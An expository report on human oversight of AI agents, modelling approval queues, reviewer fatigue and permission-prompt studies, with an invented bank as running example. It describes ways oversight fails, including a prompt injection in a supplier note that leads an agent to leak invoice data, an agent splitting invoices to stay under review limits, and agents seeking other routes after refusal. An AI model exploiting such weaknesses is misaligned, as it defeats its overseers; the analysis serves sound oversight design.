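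A bank would do better to estimate p from its own records, but this is hard because harmful payments are rare. Suppose the London branch has made 1,000 payments to changed accounts without a fraud. If the true fraud rate were 0.3 percent, the branch would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of a record that clean. With a fraud rate of 0.3 percent, a review by someone who catches 60 percent of frauds would be well worth the money.

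### What the rule leaves out

The law requires some approvals however burdensome they are. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, with no exception for cases where the burden of the second check outweighs its benefit. In California, an insurer can't let software refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, even if its clinicians seldom disagree with the software.

The rule also depends on whose losses the firm counts. If the invented bank's loan agent wrongly refuses a mortgage, the bank loses a little profit, but the applicant may lose a house. A bank that counts only its own loss in L will review hardly any refusals. It could include the applicant's loss, but some interests have no obvious price, such as a person's right to be heard before a public body stops their housing assistance. For such interests, it seems better to decide in advance that a person must be involved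 than to invent a price.

The Business Times piece points out that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. This reasoning could also excuse almost any useless approval, so the piece adds that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

Expected loss also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing £1 billion has an expected loss of £100, the same as the London branch's payments, but the bank might not survive losing £1 billion. A fixed ceiling is better for such cases because it doesn't depend on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.

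Errors can also spread from one action to the next. If the agent saves a fraudster's account number in the supplier register, later payments to that supplier go to the fraudster too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy in the model is to review either everything or nothing. If they do, some review can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and reviewing about a fifth of actions is cheapest. The parameters are illustrative, and the model assumes that review always works.

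Finally, the rule treats c as fixed, but tasks share reviewers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that each answer a person gives delays the other tasks waiting for that person, so c rises with the number of tasks waiting. The catch rate d may also fall as requests accumulate.

### A simulation of escalating too much

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores what happens if oversight capacity is limited. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a software package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately difficult, including 54 ambiguous actions and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

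A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses a language model for the rest. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs, and otherwise it goes to a reviewer. Turan assigns a cost, in points, to each outcome:

| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
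| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total was to escalate almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action (one labelled as needing approval or blocking) only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Turan acknowledges that the lowest-penalty policy largely follows from the chosen numbers. Escalating all 42 safe actions adds 42 points, which is less than the penalty for allowing one action that the guard should have blocked. The table also includes no penalty for a reviewer's mistakes.

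Turan then tested whether reviewers would agree on the labels. The reviewers were language models playing three characters: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, so these reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

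The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. Turan concludes that there is no single correct answer to which actions are risky. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it because Turan asked the models to have different attitudes to risk. Data from people also suggest it. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), people decided whether to grant apps access to things such as a microphone or their location. They refused discretionary access 54 percent of the time overall, with rates for different tasks ranging from 16 to 86 percent. However, app permissions differ from an agent's actions, and some of that range reflects differences between the tasks.

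Turan's main result comes from simulating a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20 percent at the 65th review. Turan then varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

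| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best setting. When the guard escalates less, some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when judging the rest. In this simulation, escalating less reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through until the share escalated falls to about two thirds.

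The experiment used a simulated reviewer, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Turan describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption and calls for a human study to measure how reviewers tire. The exact percentages mean little. Turan considers them lower bounds because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, but the simulated reviewer never recovers after a break, which makes the results worse than they might be in practice. All the results come from the same 125 actions, which one person chose and labelled.

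Turan excludes bank fraud from the approach because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. It can then measure whether software or people predict fraud better, and use whichever does. This is a fair reason for the invented bank not to worry much about disagreement over labels. But learning the answer weeks later doesn't make the reviewer less tired on the day, so the bank still needs to know how its catch rate changes with the number of requests.

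The bank therefore has to choose its threshold and its number of reviews together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting any threshold into the number of cases that people will have to handle. A rule that escalates 8 percent of the invented bank's 600 daily payments produces 48 requests a day. If one reviewer with a capacity of 25 handled them all and tired as Turan assumes, the chance of catching a fraud would fall to 54 percent by the last request. The bank could raise the threshold or add a second reviewer. It could also start the day with the requests that would benefit most from review, although this wouldn't help with payments that arrive later.

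## How approval queues become bottlenecks

If the invented bank sent all 600 daily payments to reviewers, and each review took four minutes on average, it would need more than five reviewers. The reviews add up to 40 hours of work, which five people can do in an eight-hour day, but with exactly five the backlog would tend to grow all day. Even with slightly fewer requests, many payments would wait longer than the bank can hold them.

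### Arrivals, reviews and waiting

The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the reviewers per hour. If 600 payments are spread over eight hours, the arrival rate is 75 per hour. The service time is the length of one review. If each review takes four minutes, one reviewer can finish 15 an hour and five can finish 75. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the team's hourly capacity, so a team of five would be at 100 percent utilisation.

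A team with no spare capacity falls behind because requests arrive unevenly. If none come for ten minutes, the reviewers sit idle, and they can't use that time on the 20 requests that arrive together later. They can never review more than 75 an hour, so they don't catch up, and the average wait keeps rising for as long as requests keep coming.

Under Little's law, the average number of requests waiting in a stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 72 requests arrive per hour and each waits 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, about 22 are waiting on average. The law doesn't depend on the pattern of arrivals, so a manager who knows the arrival rate can estimate the wait by counting open requests.

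### The waiting-time formula

Besanson predicts the wait with a standard model, the M/M/c queue, in which c reviewers share a single queue of escalations. The first M means that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ. The second means that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. If reviews average four minutes, about 5 percent take over 12 minutes. Each reviewer can complete μ reviews an hour.

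The average wait before a review begins is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy, and cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity. The Erlang C formula, which a Danish engineer developed for telephone exchanges, gives P. If a = λ/μ and ρ is utilisation, then

P = X / (X + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!), with X = (a^c / c!) / (1 − ρ).

Suppose the bank exempts enough payments from review to cut arrivals to 60 an hour. Then a is 4 and ρ is 0.8. X is about 42.7 and the other terms sum to 34.3, so P is 42.7/77, or 55 percent. The spare capacity is 15 reviews an hour, so the average wait is 0.55/15 = 0.037 hours, or 2.2 minutes.

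The table gives the results for other arrival rates, still with five reviewers and four minutes per case. All the inputs are invented.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting | Share waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 0.5 minutes | 0.4 | Almost none |
| 60 | 80% | 2.2 minutes | 2 | 1% |
| 70 | 93% | 10 minutes | 12 | 24% |
| 72 | 96% | 18 minutes | 22 | 43% |
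| 75 | 100% | No steady state | No steady state | No steady state |

When requests rise by a fifth, from 60 to 72 an hour, the wait becomes eight times as long. Having reviewers idle for a fifth of the day keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees this idle time might be tempted to fill it with more work.

The wait is just as sensitive to how long each review takes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses the same formula to model physicians who either confirm an AI system's output or make an independent diagnosis, which takes longer. It finds that near capacity, a small change in the physicians' speed can change patients' waits disproportionately. If reviewers at the invented bank phoned suppliers more often and took four and a half minutes per case instead of four, the average wait at 60 requests an hour would triple to about seven minutes.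 At five minutes per case, the wait would never level off. Each careful check delays other payments, which gives reviewers a reason to skip it.

Sharing one queue also shortens waits. If the bank gave each of the five reviewers a separate queue with 12 requests an hour, their utilisation would still be 80 percent, but the average wait would rise from 2.2 to 16 minutes because some reviewers would be idle while requests waited for a colleague. Assigning each supplier to a particular reviewer lets that reviewer get to know the supplier, but the bank loses much of the benefit of a shared queue.

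### How bursts break the model

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but an agent may process its work in batches. Suppose the payments agent runs once an hour and submits all 60 requests together. If every review takes exactly four minutes, the first five start at once, the next five after four minutes, and the last five after 44 minutes. The average wait is 22 minutes, ten times the formula's prediction, and 40 of the 60 requests wait over 15 minutes, even though utilisation is still 80 percent. The bank could avoid most of this wait by having the agent work steadily instead of hourly.

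Other bursts are harder to avoid because the escalations share a single cause. If someone imports a faulty file into the supplier register and 200 account numbers appear to change, the agent may escalate 200 payments within minutes. Five reviewers would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear them. Any real fraud case that arrived during that time would wait behind them unless the system could move it to the front.

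Besanson also defines the arrival rate per agent, so if several agents share reviewers, the bank has to add up their requests before it uses the formula. A team that keeps up with one agent in a trial can fall behind once the bank runs ten copies of it.

The model can also overestimate waits, because it applies to a queue that has run long enough for the average wait to stabilise. Close to full utilisation, this takes longer than a working day. If the reviewers start each morning with no backlog, the average wait over the day at 72 requests an hour would be closer to 10 minutes than to 18. But if the agent works through the night, the reviewers start with a backlog.

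Finally, the formula leaves out work that arises after the reviewer has decided. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human attention as a queue and includes errors that escape review and come back as rework. Suppose the bank's reviewers cut their average from four minutes to three, but one approval in 50 then leads to an hour's investigation by the same team. Including the investigations, the average rises to 4.2 minutes, and the queue moves more slowly than before.

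### When the wait exceeds the reversibility window

Suppose the bank has shortened its outgoing batch window from 30 minutes to 15, and people review payments during that window. At 60 requests an hour, nearly all reviews start in time. At 72, the average wait is 18 minutes, so many payments would leave before anyone had looked at them.

Besanson argues that an escalation is then too slow to be effective oversight, regardless of the written procedure, and that whether a human is in the loop can therefore be measured from the queue. This test is useful but too lenient, because it compares the window with the average wait. At 70 requests an hour, the average wait is only 10 minutes, but about a quarter of requests wait longer than 15 minutes, and the review itself takes additional time. The bank should instead measure the share of decisions that arrive before the window closes.

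Besanson lists four remedies: more reviewers, a different escalation rule, a fixed block, and default denial. At 72 requests an hour, a sixth reviewer would cut the average wait from 18 minutes to under two. The wait falls this much because the extra person raises spare capacity from 3 reviews an hour to 18.

The bank could also send fewer requests. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it stops proposing actions that trigger them, and claims that halving escalations this way helps an overloaded queue more than extra staff. In the example, halving the requests would cut the wait to about 10 seconds. That is shorter than with a sixth reviewer, but both waits are well within 15 minutes, so the bank might as well choose the cheaper remedy. It should also check why escalations fell. An agent that knows the rules might ask a supplier to confirm a new account before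 proposing a payment, which is helpful, but it might also split an invoice to stay below a limit.

Changing the escalation rule can also reduce requests. Besanson recommends "tightening" the rule but also says that tightening it raises the number of escalations, which is confusing. The bank needs a rule that selects fewer payments, or one that selects them earlier, leaving more time for review.

The bank could instead use a fixed block that stops the agent from paying any account that changed in the past 30 days. These payments would no longer wait for a reviewer, but every supplier that had really changed banks would have to wait a month or ask the accounts department to pay by hand. If most of them asked, the block would move the queue to the accounts department.

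Default denial keeps the queue stable even at 75 requests an hour, because payments that nobody reviews in time leave it. If requests lapse after 15 minutes, the same model implies that about 4.5 percent of payments, or 27 a day, would lapse. The lapsed payments would be those that arrived at busy moments, not necessarily the risky ones. If one in 500 payments is fraudulent, default denial would refuse about 500 legitimate payments for each fraud it stopped.

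Most of the harm would fall on suppliers, who would be paid late. If the bank applied the same rule to its customers' transfers, someone could lose a flat because the deposit did not arrive by noon, or be stranded abroad without money. These customers would also phone the bank, and the reviewers might be the ones answering the calls. If staff resubmit every lapsed payment, the requests return to the queue and default denial no longer shortens it.

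Default approval would spare customers this trouble, but a fraudster could defeat the veto by flooding the queue with a few hundred suspicious invoices before sending the one they want paid. Under default denial, the same attack could block honest payments, but that is usually easier to repair.

A bank could also send fewer payments for human review when the queue is long. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the harm from delay as rising faster as the queue grows. On that assumption, a slightly doubtful payment may be worth reviewing when the queue is empty but not when 40 requests are ahead of it. The bank would still have to review some payments however long the queue was, such as large ones to new accounts, or fraudsters would learn to strike at busy times.

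### A software company that outran its reviewers

The best evidence of a real bottleneck comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

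The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The share of pull requests with a substantive human review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent. There were so many more pull requests that the number of substantive reviews still grew by roughly two thirds, only a little more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review hardly changed.

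At first, the delays followed the pattern of an overloaded queue. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests with a substantive human review, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because the company sent more changes around careful review, partly by letting software approve them automatically, and not because that review became faster.

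He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the end than others by the same author in the same month, after accounting for size. This suggests that reviewers need longer for AI-written changes, which would add to the load even if the number of those changes stayed constant. It seems weaker evidence of a queue, because both kinds of pull request were waiting for the same busy reviewers.

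The faster pace had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes after adopting AI, and they were not disproportionately likely to publish a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change. This is some evidence that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, but these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet, and more lenient review could leave more of those.

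The study covers one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. Its developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the exact effect of AI on output is uncertain. A bank could not copy the company's solution where the law requires a person to decide. It would have to accept the longer wait, hire reviewers, or slow the agent down.

### The cost of keeping up

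Paying human reviewers can make up most of the cost of running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a banking customer service agent. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, account for only 20 to 25 percent. Halving the oversight would therefore cut variable costs by over a third, compared with about a tenth from halving the price of the model.

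McKinsey gives no method for the estimate, which leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. Agents can still save money when oversight makes up most of their cost, and its share may be high largely because other costs have fallen so much. For opening a customer's bank account, McKinsey expects people to review 10 to 20 percent of runs and still puts the total cost at about $10 to $30, down from $50 to $150.

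The number of requests may also grow faster than a firm can hire reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If this load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling a fixed team delays that point by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the invented bank, with 60 requests an hour and capacity for 75, would run out of capacity in about ten months if it hired nobody.

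Naito has not calibrated the model with data, and limits it to settings where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The bank has more control because it decides how many agents to run and what to buy. But it doesn't control who sends it invoices, and AI makes convincing fake ones easier to produce.

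An overloaded team may not have a visible queue. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Something similar could happen at the bank if it told reviewers to clear their requests by five o'clock. The average wait would look fine, so the bank also needs to track how long reviews take and what reviewers check.

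### Ways around the queue

People who find approvals burdensome may also turn them off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users can reduce these requests by writing an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without a prompt, or by starting a session that bypasses permission checks.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these could have been sensible fixed rules, such as one letting the agent list files. But 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as one allowing every Python command. The second kind is hardly narrower, because an agent that can run any Python program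 can do almost anything the user can.

Of all users, 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Firms that rely on permission prompts as their human veto may therefore have much less oversight than they think.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The figures also don't show why people bypassed the prompts. Some may have been working on a disposable test machine, where a mistake would do little harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

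A bank can prevent the most obvious shortcuts by not letting reviewers change the permission settings. It is harder to stop the accounts department from adding new account numbers to the supplier register a month early so that its payments no longer trigger a review. Each of these changes may look routine. So if escalations drop suddenly, especially while the number of payments stays the same, the bank has reason to check what people have changed.

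### When delay is the purpose

A veto can also protect people by slowing things down. Fraudsters often demand urgent payment so that the victim acts before checking. If the invented bank held every payment to a changed account for 24 hours and notified the real furniture supplier at its old address, the supplier would have time to object even if no reviewer had noticed anything suspicious.

Such a hold doesn't have to create a bottleneck. If 12 payments a day go to changed accounts, Little's law implies that about 12 are on hold at any time. Reviewers spend time on them only when a supplier replies, and the bank still makes the same number of payments per day. By contrast, when a payment waits an hour in an overloaded queue, nobody outside the bank knows about the delay, so nobody can use that time to object.

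Slow approval is often reasonable if the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm. A hospital agent's request to destroy old tissue samples could wait a week for a pathologist, since keeping the samples costs almost nothing and nobody can restore them once they are destroyed. If a public body's agent proposes to end a tenant's housing assistance, the tenant keeps receiving payments while the request waits.

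Some approvals delay a firm or public body but protect somebody else from a mistake. The organisation will tend to see such an approval as a bottleneck, while the person it protects might prefer it to be slower. A bank that measures only its own delays would probably remove these approvals first. Before it does, it should ask who benefits from the wait, and whether a shorter hold would still give them time to object.

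## What routine approval does to the reviewer

Even if the invented bank keeps its queue short, its reviewers may approve fraudulent payments they had time to check. This can happen for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Approval fatigue builds up as a reviewer works. A reviewer who phones a furniture supplier to check a payment at nine in the morning may simply click "approve" on a similar one at four. But automation bias can affect even the first request, because the reviewer already trusts the agent's judgment.

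Reviewers may also stop expecting harmful actions when these are rare, a problem known as low prevalence. If one escalated payment in 500 is fraudulent and a reviewer checks 24 a day, the reviewer will see a fraud about once a month.

The last cause is loss of skill. Someone who no longer processes invoices, or never did, may study a forged one carefully and see nothing odd about it.

| Cause | How it would show in the bank's data | How the bank could test for it |
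|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | The catch rate falls during a shift and recovers after a break | Compare similar frauds placed early and late in a shift |
| Automation bias | Reviewers miss more frauds when the agent recommends the payment, even early in the day | Hide the recommendation from some reviewers |
| Low prevalence | Reviewers catch a smaller share of frauds when frauds are rarer | Vary the share of test frauds and keep the number of requests the same |
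| Loss of skill | The catch rate falls over months and does not recover after rest | Tell reviewers that a batch contains a fraud and give them plenty of time |

Real data will rarely be this clear, because the bank learns about missed frauds late, if at all, and the causes can reinforce each other. A tired reviewer, for example, probably relies more on the agent's recommendation.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

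In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on the permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

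Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. An automated classifier, which uses a language model to judge whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
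| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, bringing the total stopped by either to 943. If they had been as good at spotting these commands as they were overall, they would have refused about 16. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot, though six cases are too few to be sure.

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 180 would have refused it and over 870 would still have approved it. Unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, which caught everything until simulated fatigue set in, the testers missed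 most dangerous commands from the start.

Even the decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the 50th sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless all along. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the dangerous command was timed. If it was set in advance to appear at a random prompt number for each tester, this bias would be less of a concern.

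### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic had the same commercial interest in this result as in its figures on bypassed prompts. It reported the numbers clearly enough for others to check the arithmetic, but it also chose what to compare.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command would not have harmed them. They may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real damage, and they were probably concentrating on the coding task. A bank employee whose only job is to look for fraud would probably catch more than 13.6 percent. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

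Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently better reviewers. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would refuse nearly any dangerous command, or perhaps every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A bank could find and hire the careful people only in the first case.

The choice of commands also affects the results. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up mostly of such commands would favour it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports a harder test with 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An earlier version of the classifier let 17 percent of them through, compared with 11 percent in the August experiment. The testers would probably have caught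 even fewer commands if the danger had been less obvious.

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a catch rate also needs to be read alongside the number of safe actions the reviewer stops. Anthropic's article doesn't give this number for the experiment. In March, the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain its high catch rate.

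Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions.

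Outside commentators have mostly accepted the result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the company's figures. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

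Anthropic conceded in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary users approve prompts with little scrutiny, but weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer can do.

### When harmful requests are common

The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People caught a much larger share in two studies where harmful requests were common.

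| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people from outside the software industry, who approved every action by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

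Low prevalence would predict this result, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that it was the cause. The second involved everyday tasks such as booking a trip and took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. Its harmful requests, which were actions that went beyond the assigned task, were also less clear-cut. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants probably didn't mind some of the actions counted as missed.

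The same study also tested, on a small scale, whether fewer prompts help. In another group, 44 participants decided only on the ten actions that the study's language model had escalated, which included all seven harmful ones. They blocked 53.9 percent of the harmful actions, no more than participants who decided on all 18 actions. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the result might differ for reviewers who handle several hundred requests a day.

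A third group wrote its own standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer harmful actions than the people who approved everything by hand, but participants felt strongly in control under all three arrangements. A bank would therefore learn little about what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch by asking them whether they feel in control of the agent.

An effect of low prevalence also seems plausible from everyday experience. The business outlet Inc. Russia quotes a Drexel University professor as saying that an AI system may work reliably for months, so employees get used to checks rarely changing the result. This is an opinion, and a better test would give similar reviewers the same task and vary only the share of harmful requests.

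### When the prompt hides the danger

A reviewer may also miss a harmful action because the prompt lacks the information needed to recognise it. In a table of approvals, this would look like inattention even if the reviewer had read every word.

Hossain and colleagues give an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

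In one experiment, 80 volunteers tested four kinds of approval prompt, 20 for each kind. Participants who saw a short description of the action approved 55 percent of unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3 percent when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 percent when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt arranged the same facts around the likely consequence, participants approved 24.2 percent.

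Better information also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 with the organised one, and participants approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and the benefit of organising the evidence, rather than just adding it, could be due to chance. But the large gap between the shortest and fullest prompts suggests that many people would refuse an unsafe action if they could see why it was unsafe.

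According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products already in use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases of damage, they don't show how often users approve such scripts safely.

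Poor prompts probably explain less of Anthropic's result, since anyone who read and understood the commands in that experiment would have seen that they were dangerous. Poor prompts could explain more at the invented bank. If the screen shows only "furniture supplier, €18,400, matches order", even a rested, skilled reviewer will approve the fraud.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggests that many click through by reflex. In March, it reported 93 percent. As with the loan officers who confirm 990 of 1,000 refusals, the rate alone can't show whether people read the requests.

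Suppose a bank's agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97 percent. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one harmful request on average, a catch rate of 3 percent. The bank can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which requests were harmful.

Users are much more critical of plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it starts work, they reject 39 percent, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But approving a plan is a different decision from approving a command. A user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, and a plan is easy to change before the work begins. Once the user has agreed to a plan, most commands that follow from it should be acceptable. So the gap between 3 and 39 percent doesn't show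 how many of the approved commands users should have rejected.

People may also oversee an agent in ways that an approval rate doesn't capture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving actions in advance towards watching the agent work and interrupting it when needed. That could be sensible where mistakes are easy to undo. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

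These figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. They also compare different people, and those who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. In about a third of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, which isn't necessarily the same as preventing harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approval as proof of growing trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to finish their work. Refusing can also create more work, since an agent will often look for another way to reach its goal and may then ask for permission again. A user under time pressure therefore has a reason to approve even doubtful requests.

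### Medication alerts

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The roles are reversed from the bank example, because the doctor proposes the action and the software checks it, but in both cases someone has to answer frequent interruptions that usually turn out to be unnecessary.

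*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts on average, depending on the study. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4 to 100 percent for drug allergy alerts and 0 to 95 percent for alerts about drug combinations.

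Two of the studies show how misleading the override rate can be. In one intensive care unit, clinicians overrode 93 percent of dose alerts, and 88.8 percent of those overrides were appropriate. In an outpatient setting, clinicians overrode 78.2 percent of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, but 29.4 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Per 100 alerts, the intensive care clinicians wrongly overrode about ten and the outpatient clinicians about 55, so a hospital that used override rates to choose which group to work with first would have chosen the wrong one.

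Five of the 23 studies looked at harmful drug effects, and in all five these increased with inappropriate overrides. The judgments of appropriateness are less certain, because each study used its own criteria and relied partly on the clinician's stated reason. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons, and a clinician in a hurry can select it without intending to do so. Within individual studies, though, the experts who judged the overrides agreed closely.

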